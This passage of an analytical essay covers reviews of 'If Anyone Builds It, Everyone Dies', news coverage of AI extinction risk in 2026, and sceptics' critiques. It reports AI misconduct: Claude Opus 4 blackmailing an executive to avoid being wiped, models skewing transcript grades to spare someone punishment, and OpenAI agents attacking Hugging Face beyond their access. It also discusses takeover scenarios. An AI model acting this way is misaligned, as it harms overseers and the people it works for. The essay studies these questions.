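Other critics thought the book offered too little evidence. Adam Becker, who has written his own book against Silicon Valley's visions of the future, wrote in the Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest, not grifters, but were "just wrong" and had failed to make a scientific case. Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, called this review scathing and thought the book deserved it. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the argument readable but fatally flawed; according to Zvi, he mainly objected to the idea that an AI can "want" anything. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*,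 similarly complained about missing empirical research. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the debate.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objected that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, not a chain of thought experiments. It also said the authors believe that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligence. Gary Marcus said much the same about them in the Times Literary Supplement. Both reviews overlooked the "if" in the book's title. As Dafoe and Russell had told Etzioni in 2016, a person can doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon and still think it dangerous. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took this position when he recommended the book.

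A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, thought the thesis was unproven because the book left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what would happen before the first superhuman system.

Even people who took the danger seriously criticized the book's remedy. Steven Levy, in Wired, could not rule out catastrophe but found the proposals for preventing it less plausible than the catastrophe itself. Aaronson supported safety testing and international bodies with the power to pause AI work, but he told Wood that a halt was now far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. Ball thought strikes on AI projects might start a nuclear war that would kill us before AI could.

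Among the favourable reviewers, David Shariatmadari of the Guardian found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Tom Whipple of the Times thought its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Lawson (2025), the editor of a journal for family doctors, found the book persuasive in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though he admitted that stating its message almost made him blush. In the Spectator's American edition, Wood called the book important and argued for caution even if the chance of extinction is slim. The British edition published Ball's hostile review three weeks later.

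Wood also quoted a sceptic at length, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that AI has no goals of its own and that anyone chased by a killer robot could just shut the door. Wood countered with an experiment in which the chatbot Claude Opus 4 learned from planted emails that an executive was having an affair, and blackmailed him to avoid being wiped. The result counts against Brooks's confidence that AI never acts as though it had goals, but it doesn't show how often a model would do this outside a situation that researchers had designed to elicit it.

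David Manheim, a defender of the book, wished people would spend less time on its style and more on its thesis. The table compares nine reviews on this point.

| Reviewer and outlet | Verdict | Premise the reviewer addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Watkins, New Statesman | Hostile | None |
| Byron, Washington Post | Unfavourable | None in the shortened version |
| Ball, Spectator (UK) | Hostile | Safeguards would fail |
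| Aron, New Scientist | Unfavourable | AI can want things |
| Marcus, Times Literary Supplement | Mixed | AI would eliminate humans, and they could not stop it |
| Lawfare | Mixed | Alignment is too hard, and AI would win |
| Collier, Asterisk | Unfavourable | AI will improve in a sudden leap |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | Favourable | AI will improve in a sudden leap |
| Wood, Spectator (US) | Favourable | AI has goals, and people could not stop it |

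Seven of the nine reviewers address a specific premise, though Ball only points out a gap and Wood leaves the objections to Brooks. The share is probably lower across all coverage of the book, because several of these reviewers follow AI closely.

### Two objections and the replies

Clara Collier edits a magazine close to effective altruism and worries about superintelligence herself, so her criticism of the book was harder to dismiss as ignorant. She thinks it is less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test", because nobody would survive a failed superintelligence to learn from the mistake. Collier replies that this assumes today's AIs are too different from superintelligence to teach us much. That assumption requires a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, which by her count gets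 only two sentences, in the introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has since spent years there.

Yudkowsky answered that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Zvi added that Sable takes over without one, and that Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to learn a lot from current systems, but not enough. Max Harms, another defender, argued that several competing AIs would make matters worse because the race would leave less time for safety work. Jeffrey Ladish thought Collier had misread the authors but conceded that the old prediction was wrong and that moderately capable AIs might help researchers with alignment. Collier stood by her objection.

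Yudkowsky is right that the danger doesn't require a sudden jump. However gradually AI improves, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody can fully practice for that moment. But the book's title says everyone dies, which is a stronger claim than that AI is dangerous. If the previous year's systems were nearly as capable and built in much the same way, people would have caught some of them misbehaving and tried out remedies. Being almost certain that all this practice would fail requires a reason to expect a sharp break from earlier systems, and Collier is right that the book barely offers one.

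Marcus objects to the book's certainty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he summed up his view as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." According to Zvi, who quotes the Times Literary Supplement review at length, Marcus agrees that nobody has solved alignment, that superintelligence might come fairly soon and that governments should worry more. But he denies that a superintelligence would inevitably win, or that it would inevitably seek to eliminate humans, since existing AIs have shown no malice. He also argues that the scenarios require AIs to build biological weapons, blackmail everyone in their way and somehow escape notice. He considers these events improbable and the chance that they all happen tiny.

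The point about malice misses its target, because the authors expect indifference. To the statistical objection, Zvi replies that the AI in the book tries many routes and keeps backups, so it doesn't need every step of one plan to succeed. The arithmetic supports him as far as the plot is concerned. If an AI had five independent routes to power, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

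1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Real attempts would not be independent, since one failure could alert people to the others. But the premises behind the plot must all hold, so their probabilities multiply, as in Cappelen and colleagues' formula for p(doom). The AI must have goals that leave people out, it must be able to win, and people must fail to correct it in time. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance gets 0.9³, or about 73%, which is terrifying but well below the near-certainty in the title.

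Zvi also replies that nobody should build a superintelligence if it has even a large chance of winning. This is a strong argument against building one, but a weaker argument for bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres, because the risk of nuclear war counts more against the strike when extinction is less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy therefore depends heavily on their certainty, which is the part of their case that the reviewers damaged most.

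### Blunt and moderate messages

Some of the sharpest disagreement was among people who already feared AI. Alexander, who calls himself a boring moderate, explains this disagreement by recalling an exchange with MIRI when he was awarding grants for AI safety. He asked why he should fund MIRI instead of better-connected groups, and MIRI answered that it had "moral clarity".

Alexander describes most people in the field as seeing perhaps a 5%, 15% or 30% chance of catastrophe and being unsure what to do. They try to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, and study how AI systems form goals. They hope the danger will be clearer, and public support stronger, by the time they need harsher measures. MIRI, whose estimate Alexander puts at around 95–99%, thinks this approach is like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

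Each side believes what it says, and each also thinks its message is better publicity. The moderates want to stay on good terms with officials, academics and companies, who prefer calm people. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might respond to someone who states the danger plainly.

Transformer's *Book Review* accepted the warning but judged that the book's flaws kept it from being the call to action the subject needed. Zack Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on a trust that helps to govern Anthropic, said that talk of certain doom keeps people from seeing other serious risks. An online critic called Nomads Vagabonds argued that people who truly expect an apocalypse should propose measures politicians might accept, since even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. He compared the authors to a watchman who expects dragons but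 turns down every modest defence.

Zvi replied that whether to campaign for modest measures depends on whether they would help prevent an AI catastrophe. He believes they would and thinks people who agree should campaign for them, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not agree, so they would be misleading the public if they asked for less than they think is needed. Raymond Arnold, another defender, thought a movement could use both kinds of advocate, with some opening the discussion by making a drastic demand and moderates then explaining which part of it they accept. The risk is that opponents will attribute the most extreme demand to everyone, though Zvi expects them to do that anyway.

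The writer Aella, whom Zvi flags as biased, mocked the hostile reviews with a story in which a man warns of an asteroid and his fellow scientists complain that it is 20% slower than he claims. The joke works if everyone agrees that the asteroid will hit. Collier refuses to set disagreements aside, arguing that different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and different laws. Transparency rules and testing could help a great deal if several AIs become dangerous gradually, but may be almost useless if one AI becomes dangerous overnight.

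Alexander admits that Yudkowsky has judged an audience better than his critics did before. Fifteen years earlier, friends suggested that writing a Harry Potter story was a poor use of his time. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and MIT students still tell Alexander in private that it led them to AI safety. But persuading students to choose a career is very different from persuading the public to demand a treaty. Alexander sees hope in the public's dislike of AI, though many of the grievances he lists, such as lost jobs, cheating students and bad art, have nothing to do with extinction.

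### A critic returns to the book in 2026

By the start of September 2026, the newsletter Changing Lanes had reposted its critical review with a disclosure. *Book Review* had objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer now acknowledged that a recent Anthropic report suggested this might be starting to happen.

Anthropic's researchers asked models to grade transcripts. When the researchers said that a negative judgment would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave positive judgments about 74% of the time. That figure fell to 3% when the researchers said a positive judgment would lead to punishment, although the models had no memory of the earlier exercise.

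A system whose grades depend on who will suffer for them is acting as if it wanted something, so the result bears on the missing premise. It is also a small example of AI failing to do the job its makers set. But these models seemed to want to spare somebody a punishment, which is a very human preference. It fits the book's prediction of alien values less well than it fits Collier's point that AIs trained on human writing pick up human values.

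## How news outlets select and frame AI risk

Nate Soares had warned about superintelligence for years and co-written a bestseller about it before the subject became front-page news. "The message never broke containment until now," he said in *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a Hindustan Times report from the second week of September 2026. His argument had not changed since the book came out a year earlier, but Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and declared that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

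### What makes a warning publishable

A warning about AI is much easier to publish if it comes from an insider, contains a number, sets people against each other or follows an event. Journalists can check an insider's job, like a famous signature in 2023, much more easily than an argument. Bode points out in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that Coxon, who was 27, had spent only four months at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal still profiled him, with a headline describing him as the "Obscure Math Geek" who had become the face of AI safety. The Irish Times quotes that headline with some amusement in *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026). Soares had a much longer record on the subject, but he did not work for a company that builds AI systems.

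A probability fits into a headline and sounds like a measurement, but news reports can easily omit its conditions. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, for example, was for the next decade, and Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade gave no probability. The Irish Times combined the two in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), asking why anyone should pay into a pension when there was a more than 10% chance of extinction before the next football World Cup. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance by the summer of 2030 would be about 4%. O'Connell's *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) credited the estimate to Coxon, while other accounts credit it to Hubinger.

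The pension column also gave a lower figure, from a study of 89 "superforecasters" (people with a better than average record of prediction) and other experts. They put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. That is less than a twenty-fifth of Hubinger's estimate, even though it covers a much longer period, and it would be less likely to make a front page.

Conflict also helps a warning get coverage. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, so reporters could seek comment from both sides. The dispute soon brought the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon onto the program of the same conference, and that pairing was itself newsworthy.

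*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) describes the news debate about AI as largely event-driven. The debate isn't scheduled around elections or parliamentary votes, so coverage grows when something happens, and journalists have more say over what the event means. For example, the film-maker Daniel Roher released a documentary about AI risk in March 2026, but it made less of an impact than he had expected. His friends and relatives started calling in the second week of September to ask how worried they should be.

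### Hype and panic in the data

Critics accuse journalists of both hyping AI and spreading panic about it. Researchers can check both complaints with a content analysis, in which coders answer the same questions about every article in a sample. Besides the study by Zai and colleagues, three are especially relevant. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined three American dailies. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared the harms that outlets in 27 countries reported. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looked more closely at six countries and at left- and right-leaning American outlets.

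| Study | Articles | Period | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 from the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three graduate students, 40 variables |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 from eight newspapers in the US, Britain, Germany and Switzerland | November 2020 to November 2022 | Eleven trained coders, with software for comparison |
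| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 that reported a harm | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against 1,060 hand-coded summaries |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 that reported a harm | January 2022 to October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against 300 hand-coded summaries |

All four samples predate 2026, and the two coded by hand end before ChatGPT came out. The samples can show what editors did in earlier years, but not in September 2026.

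Vicsek and colleagues call coverage hype only if grandiose promises coincide with a rise in the number of articles, and the year they studied didn't meet that definition. Most of the 208 articles contained no grandiose promises, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than the promises themselves. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The Wall Street Journal stressed benefits in 58% of its articles and costs in 27%, while the Washington Post stressed benefits in 29% and costs in 50%. But coverage of AI had dipped since 2019, so the study is a weak test of whether newspapers hype AI during a boom.

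The tone of articles varied widely with the sources they quoted. A quarter of the articles quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, and 71% of those were mainly positive, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. Only 32 articles quoted a former tech employee, and 56% of those were negative. The sources did not necessarily cause the tone, since a reporter already writing a critical story has good reason to call a former employee.

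Zai and colleagues examined who interprets AI for readers. Their coders credited 62.6% of the interpretations to journalists, 13.4% to business people, 11.5% to scientists and 3.2% to politicians. Of the six frames the coders looked for, progress was the most common, and ethics and morality was the least common.

The software's results were very different, with politicians as the leading voices at 32.8% and journalists down to 14.6%. This is because it counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, whether or not they had offered an opinion about AI, and tended to miss the article's writer. The hand count is therefore the better guide. The coders also found mostly positive positions on progress and the economy, while the software found mostly negative ones.

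That is a reason for caution about the two larger studies, in which GPT-4o classified most of the text. Its F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.90 in the six-country study but only 0.60 in the 27-country study, where it put 14.6% of the test items into a plainly wrong category. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases.

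Existential risk was one of the six. It appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported any harm:

| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a harm, 27 countries |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.29% |
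| Existential | 7.24% |
| Environmental | 1.86% |

The shares overlap because one article can report several risks. The existential share comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 articles about AI that Allaham and colleagues had managed to collect. Even this may overstate the share for extinction alone, since the category includes wars that might follow a loss of control over AI. The collection also consists of English-language articles outside paywalls, so it misses a good part of what officials and executives read. But the hand-coded study of three expensive American dailies points the same way. Only a few of its 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. (Only five mentioned mass unemployment, which is more surprising.)

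The six-country study doesn't give a separate share for extinction because it uses the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, which group extinction with ordinary malfunctions. It does show that political leaning affects what outlets report within a category. On AI safety and failures, left-leaning American outlets concentrated on systems that were unreliable or easy to trick, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about dangerous abilities and human extinction. The 27-country figures fit this pattern, with existential risk appearing in 9.1% of the right-leaning articles and 6.8% of the left-leaning ones.

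Other differences between left and right were bigger. Right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles on harm, against 24.9% on the left. But the right-leaning articles were often about chatbots biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones were about things like mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Left-leaning outlets covered economic and environmental harm more often, at 36.7% against 25.7% on the right. The right-leaning sample was small, at roughly 460 articles.

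Extinction took up a small part of the coverage of AI's harms up to 2024 and a tiny part of the coverage of AI, so the claim that the media spread panic about it poorly describes what outlets published. Still, an average over 34 months can hide a burst of alarm like the one in spring 2023, and these counts give a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20. They also don't show whether readers panicked.

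The evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim that the media hype AI. Extravagant language was rare, but newspapers often let people with something to sell describe AI unchallenged. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. The study runs to September 2023, so it covers the arrival of ChatGPT. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that all three papers presented AI as unavoidable and its effects as uncertain, and that comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies even without hype, because readers heard little from people who wanted to refuse the technology altogether.

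### The second week of September 2026

The week began with a different AI story. Early on Tuesday 8 September, a rumour spread on X that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, by coordinating 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The model had not solved the full problem, according to *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (Josh of Arc, 2026).

Coxon posted his resignation on X the same day. He had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The Wall Street Journal carried his warning that Tuesday, and Anderson Cooper interviewed him on CNN, so people who never look at X heard about it within hours. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* recounts that the political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's expertise in a reply to the thread.

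Hubinger's reply on Wednesday made those doubts matter less. Reporters might have treated Coxon as a junior employee with a grievance, but Hubinger led a research team at Anthropic and wasn't leaving. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, before giving his estimate. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, quotes the reply in its detailed account of the week.

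Also on Wednesday, Geoffrey Hinton appeared on Newsnight, the BBC's evening current-affairs programme, and called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton's comment was much weaker than a forecast of his own, but it meant that a Nobel prize-winner had lent the number some support on national television.

By Thursday the story had spread beyond the technology pages. Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, was watching his daughter play field hockey when two parents asked him what was going on. A pastor in Miami had already taken questions about AI at a Bible study, where one of his worship leaders said this time felt different because it was "everywhere in the press".

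On Saturday, 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that the industry should slow the rate at which AI gains new abilities so that human oversight can keep up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed within a couple of hours. The same day, Coxon told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened", and Vox ran an article headlined "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". The writer Claire Berlinski, quoted by Josh of Arc, instead saw "a minor social media brouhaha" that would have no effect on Congress.

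The wave lasted for at least another ten days. Pollsters were asking Americans about extinction by Sunday, and President Trump was dismissing the whole idea. A week later the Reuters reporters Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026) opened *Ten days that changed the course of AI* by writing that the laboratories were reeling as their creations "threatened to break humanity itself". This presents a disputed prediction as something that had already begun to happen. Alarm about AI was still making news in early December, but TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* describes a different fear, that AI might soon break the encryption that protects banks and governments.

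### Why an old warning became news

O'Connell had heard the same predictions in San Francisco, London and Oxford a decade earlier, when the people making them were on the fringe. He didn't believe the predictions then, and he had complicated feelings about seeing them in New York Times and Financial Times headlines. In 2026, reporters had new evidence to put next to the predictions.

In 2014, AI defying its makers was a thought experiment about paperclips. By September 2026, a journalist could describe more than a thousand agents coordinating attacks on private companies and name Hugging Face as a victim. *Őszinte félelem vagy cinikus trükközés* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444, notes that Anthropic's warnings came shortly after OpenAI's agents had banded together and attacked another company and then OpenAI's own system. It suggests that the danger had become tangible for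 many people outside the industry.

There is some evidence for that from business. Rakesh Shah, a vice-president at the cybersecurity company Quest Software, said that the posts from Anthropic's researchers and the Hugging Face hack together changed how his customers talked. They used to assume that nobody would target them, and now they prepare for a breach. Their fear is of hackers rather than extinction, but a reader could easily confuse the two. The hack is good evidence that agents can do serious damage that their makers did not want, but much weaker evidence about whether future systems could or would kill everyone.

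The hack can't explain the timing by itself, because it happened in July and, by Soares's account, the message got through only in September. Coxon's resignation set off a series of responses that gave editors a new development to report almost every day. On Wednesday a senior colleague agreed with him, and a Nobel prize-winner agreed more cautiously. On Saturday his former chief executive called for a slowdown, and two of the chief executive's rivals agreed. These calls for a slowdown were the most surprising development. Technology executives had often talked about how dangerous their products were, which many people regard as a form of advertising, but 444 considered it a turning point that nearly all the leading ones now wanted to slow down.

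The Navier–Stokes claim may also have helped by giving people a striking example of rapid progress on the day Coxon resigned, but the only evidence is the coincidence of dates. Prospect offers a vaguer explanation, that Coxon's posts were the final straw after unease about AI had been building for a long time. This is plausible, but it would apply to almost any week in which the story broke.

### Who counts as an expert

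The most detailed criticism of the September coverage is an essay in Prospect. The essay calls it odd that a junior researcher could start a worldwide debate, and dismaying that so few journalists asked what his claims and Hubinger's were based on. Journalists assumed, it argues, that the people who make the technology know best. It attributes Derbyshire's "Wow" to years in which the industry has set the terms of discussion, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines.

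Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and co-author of *The AI Con*, complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She wants to hear from many other kinds of experts. According to Prospect, journalists believe industry insiders whether they predict wonders or disaster, and either ignore outside critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable as commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Bode says the press's obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, the collapse of American regulators. The Irish Times columnist Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

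Editors have a good reply to part of this. Coxon reported what his colleagues believed and also presented the danger as real. He was an excellent witness to their beliefs, since he had worked at both companies, and Hubinger backed him up within a day. If senior staff at a leading AI company think their work might kill everyone, that is important news even if they are mistaken, and no outside critic could have revealed it. But his four months at Anthropic gave him much less authority on whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

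Ball's objection is strongest on that second point. A bad record of prediction is a reason to discount the next prediction, and so is a financial stake. But insiders aren't necessarily worse guides than outsiders, since they may have seen systems that nobody else has, and outsiders' forecasts may be no better. The Vicsek figures support a more modest version of his complaint. When everyone featured in an article has a stake in the product, the article usually favours it. A careful editor would therefore want a second source with no connection to the company, for a warning as much as for a sales pitch.

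Editors could also answer that they did quote sceptics. A Guardian analysis on 9 September featured both Stuart Russell, who takes the danger seriously, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction. The report that quoted Soares said that only a fringe of industry experts believe AI will lead to human extinction. That caveat was less helpful than it seems, because Coxon and Hubinger had said only that AI could kill everyone.

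The 10% figure was new on 9 September, but most of the longer criticism came later, much of it in opinion columns. Ball and Bode published on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. The Irish Times interviewed the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz for its pension column on 21 September. She said that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that estimates of AI catastrophe vary so widely because "we are clueless". Linehan's column followed the next day.

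Linehan's complaint is harder to address, since nobody knows for certain whether the warnings are right. Journalists can still explain what a forecast is based on and which parts are disputed. If Zai and colleagues are right that reporters themselves supply nearly two-thirds of the interpretation in articles about AI, they have the freedom to do so. Derbyshire could have asked Hinton why 10% was more reasonable than 1% or 50%, and her viewers would have learned something from any answer.

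## The criticism that the predictions lack evidence

Critics who say that the AI-risk arguments lack evidence mean at least three different things. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks superintelligence is a confused idea. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to stay in charge of it. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, thinks the published probabilities of extinction are guesses. Several reviewers made similar complaints about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but these four critics object to the whole line of argument. Their objections are independent, so Véliz could be right about the probabilities even if superintelligence were two years away.

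### Pinker and Alexander on superintelligence

Pinker has doubted the warnings in print since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In 2023 he said discussions of the threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and much else, and Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted his remarks with approval. He complained that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones.

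On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that such debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers and depends on who buys the tickets. That fairly describes the 2023 Munk Debate on AI. Pinker preferred bets on verifiable predictions. Alexander agreed in his reply that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing about AI dishonourable, and then turned to the arguments.

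Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can't know more about the world than observation and experiment reveal.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument only requires this trend to continue past the human level. He adds that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. He also cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, from grammar to software engineering. Finally, he mentions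 a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a human because a thing can be long but thin, or wide but hollow, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

This answers the objection that intelligence isn't a quantity. The arguments for AI risk have never required an all-knowing machine, only one that beats people at enough of the things that matter. The 80% figure describes how models compare with one another, though, so it can't show how soon the best model will overtake people at any particular skill. Alexander accepts that current systems are better at some skills than others, but expects them to pass humans even at the systems' weakest skills if they keep improving.

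A sceptic could also accept that intelligence is one quantity but argue that each extra unit of it adds less capability. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania says he reached a similar view before an email exchange with Pinker shifted his thinking further. If a second thousand hours of clever thought about an epidemic add little to the first thousand, a machine could be far cleverer than any epidemiologist without being far more powerful.

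The other half of Pinker's argument, about experiment, has held up better. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that AI took about a year to go from losing every match against the weakest Go professionals to beating the strongest every time. But the rules of Go are complete, so a computer can play millions of games against itself without physical experiments. Nobody has a comparably complete simulator for a disease or an economy. Alexander's examples of progress, including translation, sonnets and mathematics, don't require a laboratory either.

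Pinker's point about experiment is therefore a reason to expect slower progress in biology than in mathematics. It doesn't show that people would remain in control, since a hostile system could do a lot of harm with existing knowledge. Hacking, for example, needs no new science, and a system can test an attack on a computer within seconds.

Pinker also thinks that the doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Readers commenting on an earlier exchange, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, were dismayed by his phrase "alpha-male lust for domination". They thought he had missed instrumental convergence, the claim that power and survival help with almost any goal. Clark gives the same reply in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, writing that the danger requires only "competence aimed at a goal". LeCun and Zador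 had received this answer in 2019, and Pinker's argument holds up no better against it than theirs did. He would have a stronger case if he used Thorstad's objection. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but asks why an AI would want it enough to disempower everyone.

Pinker calls the paperclip story preposterous, partly because it assumes a system that pursues only one goal. He is right that today's chatbots are nothing like this, since they weigh several considerations at once and usually understand what people mean. But the paperclips are an illustration, and the argument also applies to a system with many goals if none of them protects people.

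According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the open letter, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, but he thinks talk of doom does nothing to reduce these dangers. His remedy is careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander also wants better safety research, so their main policy disagreement is over Alexander's other proposal, an international agreement to slow AI down.

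Pinker's essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) appeared in Quillette on 23 November. It opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, higher than the chance of Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He adds that the forecasters' most likely year, 2027, was then about six weeks away.

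The last point is misleading. The forecasters had named 2027 as the most likely year for building human-level AI, and the passage Pinker quotes sets the killing in mid-2030. The comparison with Rubio makes Alexander's estimate sound absurd without giving a reason to think it wrong, but it does raise a good question about where the estimate comes from. Four days later, Pinker took that question to another general audience on *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast episode presented by Shermer (2026).

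Alexander was more convincing on whether intelligence is a quantity, and instrumental convergence is an answer to Pinker's argument about domination. Pinker's claim about experiment still limits how fast a takeover could plausibly happen, and Alexander has a harder time answering his question about where the probabilities come from.

### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor make a criticism that doesn't depend on Pinker's theory of intelligence. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they explain to general readers that "AI" is a name for very different products. They most strongly criticize software marketed as able to predict what people will do, such as commit a crime or do well in a job. They accept that chatbots and image generators work, though unreliably. On extinction, they think people should worry much more about what other people will do with AI than about what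 it might do on its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed this into the normal technology view in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their precedents is electricity. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and owners took decades to redesign buildings and jobs around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, because firms have to change how they work before they can use a new ability, and because regulators and customers punish serious mistakes.

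Slow adoption matters for safety because it gives people time to notice faults. On this view, an AI system has to work well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. Operators can also control it with methods they already use on other software, such as restricting its access, monitoring it and adding automatic cut-offs. None of these methods requires engineers to give the system perfect goals. This reply to the AI-risk arguments is more useful than saying that superintelligence is impossible, because it includes a practical programme.

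Some events in 2026 fit the view. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, reports that a large and growing share of programmers now supervise AI agents instead of writing code themselves. This adoption was fast, but it happened in a trade where, unlike in hospitals and electrical grids, people can test the work and undo most mistakes.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took access to another company's systems without anyone at OpenAI deciding, after careful trials, to grant it. According to Singal, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. An AI can evidently gain some power without anyone choosing to adopt it. Pinker's surprise at the companies' recklessness is also awkward for the forecast, which depends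 on people being careful with consequential systems.

They could reply that the agents exploited poor security, which better security would fix. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two longtime critics of environmental predictions of doom, makes a similar argument. It finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, but stresses that software doesn't need to be autonomous to do terrible damage. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, also let a sceptic explain what the rogue-agent incidents did and didn't show.

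The dispute is therefore about whether security can improve as fast as the systems it has to contain. One attack can't settle that, but it shows that slow adoption by cautious institutions is not enough protection if the developer fails to contain a system before anyone adopts it.

### Probabilities without a model

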